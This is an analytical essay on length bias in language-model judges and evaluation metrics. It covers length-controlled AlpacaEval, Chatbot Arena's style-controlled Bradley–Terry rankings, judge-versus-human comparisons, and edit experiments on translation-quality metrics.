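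A study comparing documents of equal length would need about 400 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true quality advantage of 7 points. If repeated judgements by the same lawyers double the margin of error, as they did in the original data, it would need about 1,600, slightly more than the lawyers made in the entire original comparison.

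## Chatbot rankings: adjusting win rates for answer length

The legal study had almost no pairs in which the weaker document was longer. Length differences vary more in chatbot rankings, because a chatbot that usually writes less than a rival will still write more on some questions. Since 2024, two well-known rankings have used a regression on these differences to adjust for length.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions chosen to resemble what people typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. In the 2024 version, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo supplied a baseline answer to every instruction and was also the judge model. For each instruction, it compared the baseline answer with the tested system's answer and gave a probability that the tested system's was better. The system's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

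AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the two answers but didn't control for length, because human raters in their data had shown similar biases. This became a problem when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, since a system could raise its rank by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by changing the baseline model's prompt. The model's win rate against its own usual answers was 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

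### Predicting the win rate at equal length

Their correction is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the system's answers were as long as the baseline's. It begins with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

preference = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / SD of length differences) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the system's general advantage over the baseline. The second is the effect of length, measured here in characters. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so extra characters matter less once the length difference is large. In the third term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients describe how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty.

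Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties from more than 120 systems together. They then fitted the other coefficients for each system separately, so that adding a new system wouldn't change the old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, calculated the predicted preference for each instruction and averaged the results:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

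Two systems from the March 2024 leaderboard show what this does:

| System | Average length | Win rate | Adjusted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Snorkel's tuned version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |

GPT-4's answers were on average 909 characters shorter than the baseline's. To see how its win rate could nearly double, ignore the differences between instructions and suppose that the standard deviation of the length differences is 900 characters, φ is 1.1 and the system term is −0.84. The length term is then

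1.1 × tanh(−909 / 900) = −0.84

GPT-4's predicted preference is logistic(−1.68), or 16%, with the length term and logistic(−0.84), or 30%, without it. For the Mistral system, the same rough approach gives a length term of about +0.22, and removing it lowers the predicted preference from 35% to 30%. Before the correction, the Mistral system's win rate was more than twice GPT-4's. The correction made them level and moved GPT-4 up 20 places.

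Fitting each system separately also keeps quality differences between systems from distorting the length coefficient, because the coefficient comes from comparing instructions on which the same system wrote relatively more with those on which it wrote relatively less. But a system may write more on the subjects it handles best. Length is then partly a mediator, and the correction removes some of the credit for better answers.

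The correction is also less certain for systems that nearly always write less than the baseline. If few of GPT-4's answers were as long as the baseline's, its corrected win rate of 30.2% depends heavily on how the correction assumes length affects win rates. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised its uncorrected win rate to 23.2% but didn't entirely solve this problem. The correction still raised that figure to 33.8%, which suggests that even these answers were mostly shorter than the baseline's.

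Developers could exploit this weakness by keeping a system's best answers of about the baseline's length and cutting the rest to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the unadjusted win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted one was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the system before attributing them to length. This reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted one.

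### Brief and verbose prompts

Dubois and colleagues gave six systems the same instructions to be concise or detailed. The table shows their win rates before and after the correction:

| System | Brief prompt | Usual prompt | Verbose prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
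| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% → 4.5% | 2.6% → 5.9% | 2.9% → 6.8% |

The length correction works well for GPT-4 Turbo and almost perfectly for Mixtral. Across the systems, the spread in win rates between the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10% of the average win rate.

The adjustment works less well for Claude 2.1, whose adjusted win rate still rose 5 points with the verbose prompt. That brought it level with GPT-4's usual answers, so a developer could still benefit from asking for more detail. However, we shouldn't expect even a perfect correction to make a system's three adjusted win rates equal, because some of the concise answers probably left out useful material, and a fair judge would mark them down for it.

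### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The main evidence for the correction is a comparison with Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 systems rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction.

Raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 would be a useful gain, even though both numbers are close to 1. In a ranking of 38 systems, a system's positions on the two lists typically differ by 3.8 places at a correlation of 0.94 and by 2.2 places at 0.98. But the improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that the correction improved agreement is suggestive at best.

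Simpler corrections helped too. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave a correlation of 0.96. Averaging a system's results on instructions where its answer was longer with its results where it was shorter gave 0.95, but this method was very easy to exploit. Cutting answers short raised the win rate by 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

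These correlations concern whole systems, whose win rates are averaged over 805 instructions. As with the lawyers' pooled choices, averaging can produce a nearly perfect order from individual judgements that are not much better than chance. The systems also ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which are easy to tell apart. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge picks the right answer to a particular question, and the correction doesn't change those individual verdicts.

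Chatbot Arena's voters may reward length themselves. Dubois and colleagues call the site a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in a similar ranking, responses won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Part of that difference may arise because better models write longer answers, but Scale AI found that users still favoured longer responses in a regression that controlled for model strength.

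It is therefore a little surprising that adjusting AlpacaEval for length brought its rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. One plausible reason is that some developers had tuned their systems to do well on AlpacaEval. The systems that lost the most places were open models trained on preference data, which Dubois and colleagues say is consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Length would then have become a poor guide to how much people liked those systems, even if people generally prefer longer answers. A comparison with human rankings that also control for length would be more informative, and Chatbot Arena introduced such rankings a few months later.

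### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena ranks systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths:

chance that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B)

If chatbot A has a strength 0.5 higher than chatbot B's, it should win 62% of their contests. If B's strength is also 0.5 higher than C's, A should beat C 73% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

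In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site added differences in style to this regression, as described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

chance that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄)

The four Z variables are differences in length (in tokens) and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the calculation starts with

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

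An answer of 40 tokens differs from one of 20 by 0.33 on this measure, while an answer of 520 tokens differs from one of 500 by only 0.02. LMSYS then normalised each variable so that it could compare the coefficients.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's should win 56% of the time. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. When formatting was left out, the length coefficient rose only to 0.267. LMSYS reasonably concluded that length was the dominant style factor.

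The coefficient doesn't determine which systems move most in the ranking, though, as these positions from August 2024 show:

| System | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, but controlling for formatting moved it up eight. How far a system moves also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' and how close they are in strength.

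Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, this regression uses a single length coefficient for all systems. The coefficient comes largely from comparing votes on the same two systems when one system's answers were relatively longer and when they were relatively shorter. LMSYS warns that length may still be related to substance in those votes. For instance, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. The group said it hoped to run randomised trials to address this.

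The site later became a company called LMArena, now Arena, which still uses the method. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says in an August 2025 entry that the search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there. This implies that style control was already the default for at least some other rankings. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for other biases in votes from a new type of comparison. One is for the answer shown on the left, and the other is for systems from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. The 0.249 figure is from 2024, but LMArena (2025) described the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

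Deciding when to stop adding terms is hard. Arena also tried controlling for emojis and emotional tone, and found that neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena says is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. If so, controlling for tone would take credit away from systems for doing what the user asked.

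### When the extra length is useful

The same objection applies to length, since readers often want the information in a longer answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports this with experiments in which length affected the judge models' preferences through information mass, the part of quality that depends on length. Removing the effect of length therefore also removes credit for content.

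The paper nevertheless proposes its own adjustment, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. The judge then sees two answers of similar length, so there is no need to estimate which it would have preferred if their lengths had been similar.

A system can still win by giving more information in an answer of the same length. But if its answers are longer because they contain more information, it gets no credit for the extra material, since the comparison allows its opponent the same length.

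The quality of the opponent's answers may also vary with their length. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won only 22.9% of comparisons with its usual answers, and 41.9% after adjusting for length. If the short reference answers are similarly weak, a system that writes briefly will face easier opponents. Its win rate then measures how good its answers are for their length, which isn't necessarily how useful they are.

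The reply to the objection is that the adjusted and unadjusted win rates measure different things. The unadjusted rate is how often the judge prefers a system's answers as written. Someone choosing a chatbot needs this figure if the judge shares their taste, because they will be reading those answers. The adjusted rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the system's answers if length gave neither side an advantage. It is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version has improved or merely writes more.

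Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length. The Mistral system's 19-point lead over GPT-4 reflected the judge's real preferences, and the correction can't show whether the extra 1,476 characters per answer were worth reading. This is a good reason to publish both the raw and corrected rankings, as Arena does.

### Modelling the gap between judge and human

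Anyone who wants a judge model to predict human votes has a third question, which is whether the judge rewards length more or less than people do. Bridge, the statistical model that Maia Polo and colleagues used to compare judge models with human raters, addresses this directly:

judge's score = β × human preference + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × second feature + …

The score and the preference are both positions on an unobserved scale, which ordered logistic regression links to the actual ratings. With only two possible verdicts, the judge's score is the log-odds that it chooses one of them. The researchers then regress the human ratings on that score and the features, and rearrange the result to get the γ coefficients. A positive γ for length would mean that the judge puts more weight on length than people do.

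For GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, the length coefficient was −0.90 on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena and −0.49 on a second data set. By this measure, the judge gives too little weight to length, which seems to contradict the case for correcting AlpacaEval for length. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they analysed individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared whole systems. They consider their approach more direct and reliable.

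Both results can be right. Suppose an extra standard deviation of length raises human preference by 0.5 and the judge's score by 0.3. The judge favours long answers, but less than people do, so removing its preference for length would widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 and make it worse at predicting individual votes. The ranking of systems could still improve if some developers had lengthened their systems' answers to raise the judge's scores without making people like the answers more.

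However, the negative coefficients may not mean that the judges undervalue length. Bridge has no term for the judge's own errors, such as mistakes about which answer is correct. If people like longer answers and the judge's score is a noisy measure of their preferences, length helps to predict those preferences even after accounting for the score, and Bridge attributes this to the judge undervaluing length. Suppose that a judge values length exactly as people do, that human preference has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates at 0.30 with length, and that the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Bridge would estimate a length coefficient of about −0.33, when the true value is zero.

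The results fit this explanation fairly well. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the coefficient was −0.54 for GPT-4.1 but −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, which probably makes more errors. But smaller models may also undervalue length more, which would produce the same pattern. Noise less readily explains why all the judges favoured bold text more than people did. If voters like bold text slightly, as LMSYS's coefficient suggests, noise should have pushed that estimate in the other direction.

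The researchers tested Bridge by adding known biases to a judge's scores, and Bridge recovered them well. But in those tests the same model, GPT-4o mini, supplied both the judge's scores and the simulated human ratings, so there was little reason for the two to differ apart from the added bias. A harder test would also add independent errors to the judge's scores. The existing data could help too, because several judges rated the same answers, and their disagreements would show the size of the errors they don't share.

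## Language-model judges compared with human ratings at equal length

In one study of peer reviews of conference papers, controlling for length removed most of one result but hardly changed another, even though the judge model and method were the same.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score how well 1,155 human and 101 AI peer reviews were reasoned, from 1 to 5, without seeing the papers under review. The human reviews came from the 2025 rounds of three large AI conferences, and the AI reviews came from a public showcase of a reviewing system built at Stanford. The AI reviews scored 0.65 points higher on average, but they were also longer. In a regression that controlled for conference and the logarithm of length in characters, the gap fell to 0.17 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31).

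The amount a length control removes depends on how much the groups differ in length:

raw gap − adjusted gap = effect of log length × difference in average log length

The effect of log length was 0.36 points per unit. If length accounts for the whole 0.48-point fall, the AI reviews must have been nearly four times as long as the human ones, a difference of about 1.33 in log length.

The same judge also scored older reviews from one of the conferences, ICLR. The average score fell by 0.23, from 3.03 in 2021 to 2.80 in 2025, and by 0.21 after controlling for length. By the same formula, the reviews from those two years differed in length by only about 6%, so controlling for length would have changed the result little even if the judge gave long reviews much higher scores.

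### What the remaining 0.17 points mean

The figure of 0.17 is less certain than its interval suggests. The regression has a constant, a term for AI reviews and a term for each of the three conferences. But any review that didn't come from a conference is an AI review, so the AI term duplicates information in the other terms, and the data can't determine all the coefficients. Statistical software usually drops one term or divides the effect among them. If it dropped a conference, 0.17 is the gap between the AI reviews and those from that conference. If it divided the effect, 0.17 may not be the gap between any two groups.

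The effect of length may also differ between short and long reviews. The shortest tenth of the human reviews, at 495 characters or fewer, averaged 2.66, and the rest averaged 2.88. If the effect were 0.36 throughout, that difference of 0.22 would mean the other reviews were typically less than twice as long, which seems unlikely. The effect is therefore probably weaker among short reviews, and the adjustment for the much longer AI reviews depends on how strong it is among long ones.

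Some of the 0.48-point gap may be deserved. The scoring guide rewards reviews that cite specific evidence and explain why a weakness matters, and both take space. Nobody rated the reviews' quality, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap people would have endorsed. The closest substitute for human ratings was comments by area chairs, who oversee the reviewing. The 37 reviewers they criticised scored about the same as 109 others who had reviewed the same papers, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

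A small experiment in the same study fixed length in advance. For each of 35 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two reviews of about 250 words. One centred on a specific concern that the authors could in principle refute, and the other made only superficial requests. The review with the specific concern scored higher for 33 of the 35 papers. Length can't explain this, so the score responds to something in the content. However, the same family of models wrote and scored the reviews, and nobody checked that the concerns were correct.

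### When controlling for length raises a correlation

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, which does have human ratings, the control changed very little. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gave three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people rated every answer from 0 to 100, and so did two small judge models. The answers were short, with a median of 77 characters. The table shows the correlations:

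| Judge | Judge and length | Humans and length | Judge and humans | Judge and humans, controlling for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.275 | 0.265 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.108 | 0.159 | 0.340 | 0.364 |

Length could not have explained much here, because character count correlated with the human ratings at only 0.159. Both models' scores correlated with the ratings more strongly.

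Qwen's correlation rose because the partial correlation formula subtracts the product of the two correlations with length, and for Qwen that product is negative. Subtracting −0.017 raises 0.340 to 0.357. For Llama the product is 0.014, which lowers 0.275 to 0.261. Dividing by 0.98, to allow for the variance that length explains, gives 0.364 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama.

Qwen's score alone explains 11.6% of the variance in the human ratings, and length alone explains 2.5%. Together they explain 15.4%, more than the sum of the two. The raters scored longer answers slightly higher, while Qwen scored them slightly lower. This difference hid some of their agreement about everything else, an effect statisticians call suppression.

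Suppression can also occur when a judge gives length far too much weight. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.40 with the human ratings and at 0.60 with length, while the ratings are uncorrelated with length. The partial correlation is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50. Controlling for length raises the correlation because it removes the judge's length bias from the scores. A rise is therefore not evidence that the judge ignores length, but it does suggest that correcting the scores for length would make them more useful.

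The rise for Qwen is small and uncertain. Its 95% interval is 0.006 to 0.051, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treated the three answers to each question as independent. Qwen's correlation with length was not quite significant by the usual test (p = 0.06).

A single length control for all 300 answers could also hide opposite effects in different tasks. A fifth of the questions were mathematical and a fifth were writing tasks. If the raters preferred short answers in mathematics and long ones in writing, the overall correlation of 0.159 would understate how much length mattered to them. The judges did behave differently across tasks. Llama's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.592 on factual questions and at 0.026 on mathematics.

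### Is the judge more drawn to length than people are?

If raters like long answers too, a judge's own correlation with length says little about whether it is biased relative to them. *Play Favorites* compared the two directly. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and then rated all 5,364 answers, and three trained raters scored each answer as well. The main aim was to find out whether models favour their own answers, but the researchers also fitted a version with a term for length. Leaving out the terms for self-preference, it was roughly

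judge's rating = constant + β × human rating + γ × length

As mentioned earlier, γ was effectively zero, meaning that among answers people rated equally, the judges did not prefer the longer ones.

Like the experiment with trainee teachers, this comparison measures only the difference in how much credit two groups give to length, so it doesn't show that either group was unbiased. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes judges and raters share any preference for length.

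Noise in the human ratings makes a γ of zero slightly more informative. The raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. This implies a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of three raters, although alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all ratings are high, as they were here. A noisy rating reflects only part of the raters' preference for longer text, so the regression attributes the rest to the judge. If length had a correlation of 0.30 with the raters' true preferences, a judge with identical preferences would have a γ of about 0.15 standard deviations.

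A γ near zero therefore suggests that the judges valued length no more than the raters did, and perhaps less, as Maia Polo and colleagues found with Bridge. Bridge predicts the human rating from the judge's, so the judge's errors bias its estimate in the opposite direction. But *Play Favorites* reports the result without a coefficient or an interval, so the judges may still have valued length modestly more or less than the raters did.

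### Counting how often each picks the longer answer

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure and got a different result. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator and twelve judge models each chose the better answer or declared a tie on five criteria. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than the annotators did, by between 1.8 points (Llama 3.1 8B) and 11.3 points (GPT-4o mini).

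| Criterion | Pairs the annotators called a tie | Annotators picking the longer answer | Judges picking the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 42.7% | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 57.2% | 63.4% |
| Safety | 94.6% | 51.0% | 57.2% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 67.8% | 71.0% |

A tie counts as half a vote for the longer answer, so frequent ties bring that answer's share of the votes closer to 50%. The annotators called far more ties than the judges did, which accounts for some of the gap between them. When the annotators did not call a tie on overall quality, they chose the longer answer roughly 70% of the time, close to the judges' 71%.

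Ties can't fully explain the difference between the judges and the annotators. On overall quality, they differed by 0.2 points when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, but by 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. If annotators also called about 14% of those uneven pairs a tie, that could have lowered their figure by at most 7 points.

The pairs that annotators called ties are perhaps the most informative, since they come closest to holding quality constant. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time across all criteria. A judge unaffected by length should choose the longer answer about 50% of the time. But annotators may call a tie when one answer is only slightly better, and the longer answer may be slightly better more often. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in their data,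 so the figures don't isolate the effect of verbosity.

Random errors also pull the share of decisions favouring the longer answer towards 50%, which can make a poor judge look unbiased. Qwen2.5-7B picked the longer answer 1.9 percentage points less often than the annotators did, but in about half of its decisions it chose the same position, usually the first, even after the researchers swapped the answers. Those decisions count as an even split between longer and shorter answers, so it must have picked the longer answer roughly 66% of the time in the rest. Errors by the annotators pull their share towards 50% too. Only one person labelled each pair, so a judge with the same preferences but fewer errors would appear to prefer longer answers more than the annotators do.

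The gap also depends on who the annotators are. In Hindi, annotators chose the longer answer 77% of the time and the judges about 74%, a gap of 2.8 points. In Norwegian, annotators chose it 52.7% of the time and the judges about 62%, which was 8.9 points more often. The judges' rate therefore differed between the two languages in the same direction as the annotators' rate, but by less. The languages also differed in the number of pairs and in the models that wrote some of the answers, so these gaps may not reflect the languages themselves.

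### Balancing the sample

Researchers can also change the mix of documents so that preferring length, or something related to it, no longer helps the judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* did this with pairs of answers about images. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the paper raised that share to 50%.

The fall in accuracy after balancing, to about 55% for several judges, follows from their accuracy on the two kinds of pair. In this table, "right" means preferred by people, and the last column is the average of the first two:

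| Judge | More informative answer right | More informative answer wrong | Original mix | Even mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| Always picking the more informative answer | 100% | 0% | 68% | 50% |

On the original mix, always picking the more informative answer beats all three models. Balancing the mix removes that advantage and also shows a difference in performance between GPT-4o and Gemini, which had looked equally good. The researchers argue that the even mix better reflects the judges' real performance. I would say instead that a judge working on answers like the original ones will still be correct about two-thirds of the time, and that the even mix shows how much it contributes beyond a preference for informative answers.

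The researchers call the difference between the first two columns informativeness bias and say it should be near zero for an unbiased judge, but that holds only if the human labels are correct. If annotators mislabelled one pair in ten at random, a perfect judge would appear to be 96% accurate on pairs labelled in favour of the more informative answer and 77% accurate on the rest, a difference of 19 points. This is because most pairs favour the more informative answer, so the mistakes make up a larger share of the smaller group. The researchers found many labelling errors and corrected them by hand. GPT-4o's difference of 59 points is far too large to come from a plausible number of remaining errors, but smaller differences might.

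Controlling for length would not have removed this preference. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness but no new information, and kept the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. GPT-4o's difference fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini's from 40.6 to 33.7. The remaining differences may be too high, because the padded answer was usually the less informative one and the judges may also have penalized its repetition.

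### A score with no relation to length

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that research a question and write a long report. GPT-5.2 scored 800 reports, written by 16 systems on 50 tasks, using a detailed rubric and guidance from experts. The correlation between score and word count was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

If a score has no linear relation to length, length can't account for its correlation with human ratings of the same reports. The partial correlation formula subtracts the product of the score's correlation with length and the ratings' correlation with length. Here that product is zero, so controlling for length can only leave the correlation unchanged or strengthen it. But random numbers would also be uncorrelated with length, so this doesn't show that the score measures quality. A correlation of zero can also hide a bias. If weaker systems padded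 their reports and the judge gave some credit for padding, the lower quality and the extra credit could cancel out. And if experts preferred the longer reports for good reasons, a score unrelated to length would miss something they valued.

The evidence for a zero correlation is also weaker than it would be with 800 independent reports. Han and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task, to check that tasks favouring long reports did not cancel out tasks favouring short ones. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 for 36 of the 50 tasks. With 16 unrelated reports per task and no true correlation, only about 27 tasks would fall in that range by chance. The most likely reason the correlations cluster more tightly is that the same systems write the longer reports on every task, so the 50 tasks largely repeat one comparison of 16 systems. With only 16 independent observations, a correlation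 of −0.02 would be compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5.

The evidence that the scores are valid comes from a separate comparison, in which two experts each rated the same 45 reports, three for each of 15 tasks. Within a task, GPT-5.2's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.81, which matches the correlation between the two experts. Han and colleagues did not control for length here. Doing so separately for each task is impossible, because with three reports the partial correlation is always 1 or −1. They could pool the tasks, or rank the reports by word count and compare that ranking with GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 put 89% of the pairs of reports in the same order as the experts did, and a ranking by word count would agree with the experts on every pair in which they preferred the longer report.

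## Translation scores: varying length while quality stays the same

An edit experiment estimates the effect of length by comparing the scores of two versions of the same document that differ in length but not in quality. Controlling for length instead compares different documents of equal length. Translation suits edit experiments because the source text determines what every version should convey.

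Quality estimation means scoring a translation against its source text, without a human reference translation. Many quality estimation metrics imitate annotators who mark each error and deduct 1 point for a minor one and 5 for a major one. A perfect translation scores 0 under this scheme whatever its length, so the experimenter knows what score the metric should give.

### Adding correct sentences

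Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, took translations from English into ten languages, edited by human experts, and assumed they contained no errors. They scored the first segment (one or two sentences) of each document, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. They measured length in tokens and left out documents whose five segments together exceeded 500 tokens.

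Scores fell as the passages grew. These are the ranges across languages in the original October 2025 version of the paper:

| Metric | Type | Fall from one segment to five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-24 | Trained on human ratings | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| CometKiwi | Trained on human ratings | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| AutoMQM | Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned to mark errors | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge model | 1.8 to 8.5 |

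The metrics don't all use the same scale, so the sizes of the drops are hard to compare. A later version of the paper reports that MetricX-24 scored the five-segment passage worse than the first segment in 80% of 472 documents.

The result depends on the translations being free of errors. If the editors had missed one minor error in every four segments, the correct deduction would rise from 0.25 points for one segment to 1.25 for five. That would explain the smallest of MetricX-24's falls without any bias. But a fall of 8.5 points would require more than two such errors in every added segment, which seems unlikely in edited text.

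In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) appear to find the opposite. They gave GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models ordinary machine translations, including their errors, in pieces averaging about 100, 500 and 2,700 tokens. The models flagged fewer errors in a long text than in the same text split into segments. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked translation systems less accurately on longer texts.

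The two findings are compatible because the studies use different baselines. Suppose a judge model reports an average of 0.5 errors in each of five segments when it evaluates them separately, and 1.5 errors in total when it evaluates them together. Zhang and colleagues would compare the 1.5 with the 0.5 for the first segment and conclude that length adds false errors. Domhan and Zhu would compare it with the total of 2.5 and conclude that length makes the judge miss errors.

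Domhan and Zhu suspect the models tend to give short replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists for a document's separate segments totalled about 1,000 tokens, but its reply about the whole document averaged about 300. Showing a model the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time largely fixed the problem.

### Saying the same thing in more words

Adding sentences increases a text's content as well as its length, so in a second experiment Zhang and colleagues held the source text fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded each translation five times, and the researchers kept the shortest and longest versions. For the later version of the paper, two professional annotators per language compared each pair, without labels showing which was longer. Both judged the quality equal in 1,759 of 1,851 pairs, and the researchers dropped the other 92.

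An unbiased metric should prefer the shorter version half the time, counting a tie as half a preference:

| Metric | Type | Preferred the shorter version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi | Trained on human ratings | 55.3% |
| MetricX-24 | Trained on human ratings | 54.2% |
| xCOMET-XL | Trained on human ratings | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted judge model | 50.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted judge model | 49.5% |
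| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge model | 41.5% |

With 1,759 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.3 points. The trained metrics therefore lean slightly towards shorter translations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leans more strongly towards longer ones. The results for Llama and Qwen are less certain because many of their replies were not in a usable format, which left fewer than 1,000 pairs for each and relatively few of the longest texts.

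Most of the tests in earlier sections checked for models that reward length. A test that only checked whether a metric chose the longer text more than half the time would pass all three trained metrics, even though they are biased against long texts. Anyone using one of these metrics to pick the best of several candidate translations would tend to get a shorter one, even when longer ones were just as good. The direction of the bias can also depend on how the text becomes longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave passages lower scores as correct sentences were added, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred wordier versions of the same content.

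### Training on errors per token

Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX-24's penalty for added sentences to its training data, which contains few long translations without errors. The model therefore learned to predict errors in long texts. This is reasonable for ordinary machine translations, which usually contain more errors when they are longer, but it biases the score against texts that are both long and correct.

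They argue that the model's size isn't to blame, because larger versions of MetricX-24 preferred shorter translations at least as often as smaller ones did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they tested it on the reworded translations and not on the growing passages. Their better evidence comes from retraining the model to predict

error density = error points / length

and then multiplying the prediction by length to get back to a total. The retrained model's penalty grew more slowly once passages had more than three segments. But this correction can't remove the penalty entirely unless the model predicts a density of zero for correct text. Any positive density, multiplied by length, still gives a larger deduction to a longer passage.

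The researchers' claim that the correction doesn't reduce agreement with human ratings holds for single sentences. For texts of up to 2,000 tokens, agreement fell slightly, from 85.9 to 84.7 on one standard measure and from 74.5 to 73.1 on another. Giving the metric a human reference translation also reduced the penalty, but that helps only when someone has already translated the text.

### What the edit must leave alone

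Both experiments rely on the same subtraction:

change in score = effect of length + effect of any change in quality + effect of any other change

If the edit changes only length, the last two terms are zero. This method is more informative than a regression because the experimenter doesn't need to know how length and quality are related in ordinary documents.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that scores on unedited documents can't provide the same information, even with a panel of judge models. In their simplest case, every judge's score mixes quality with a nuisance variable such as verbosity. Swapping the two leaves the pattern of scores unchanged, so even unlimited data would not reveal which is which. Comparing the judges' scores for an original and an edited version solves this, because the contribution of quality cancels out.

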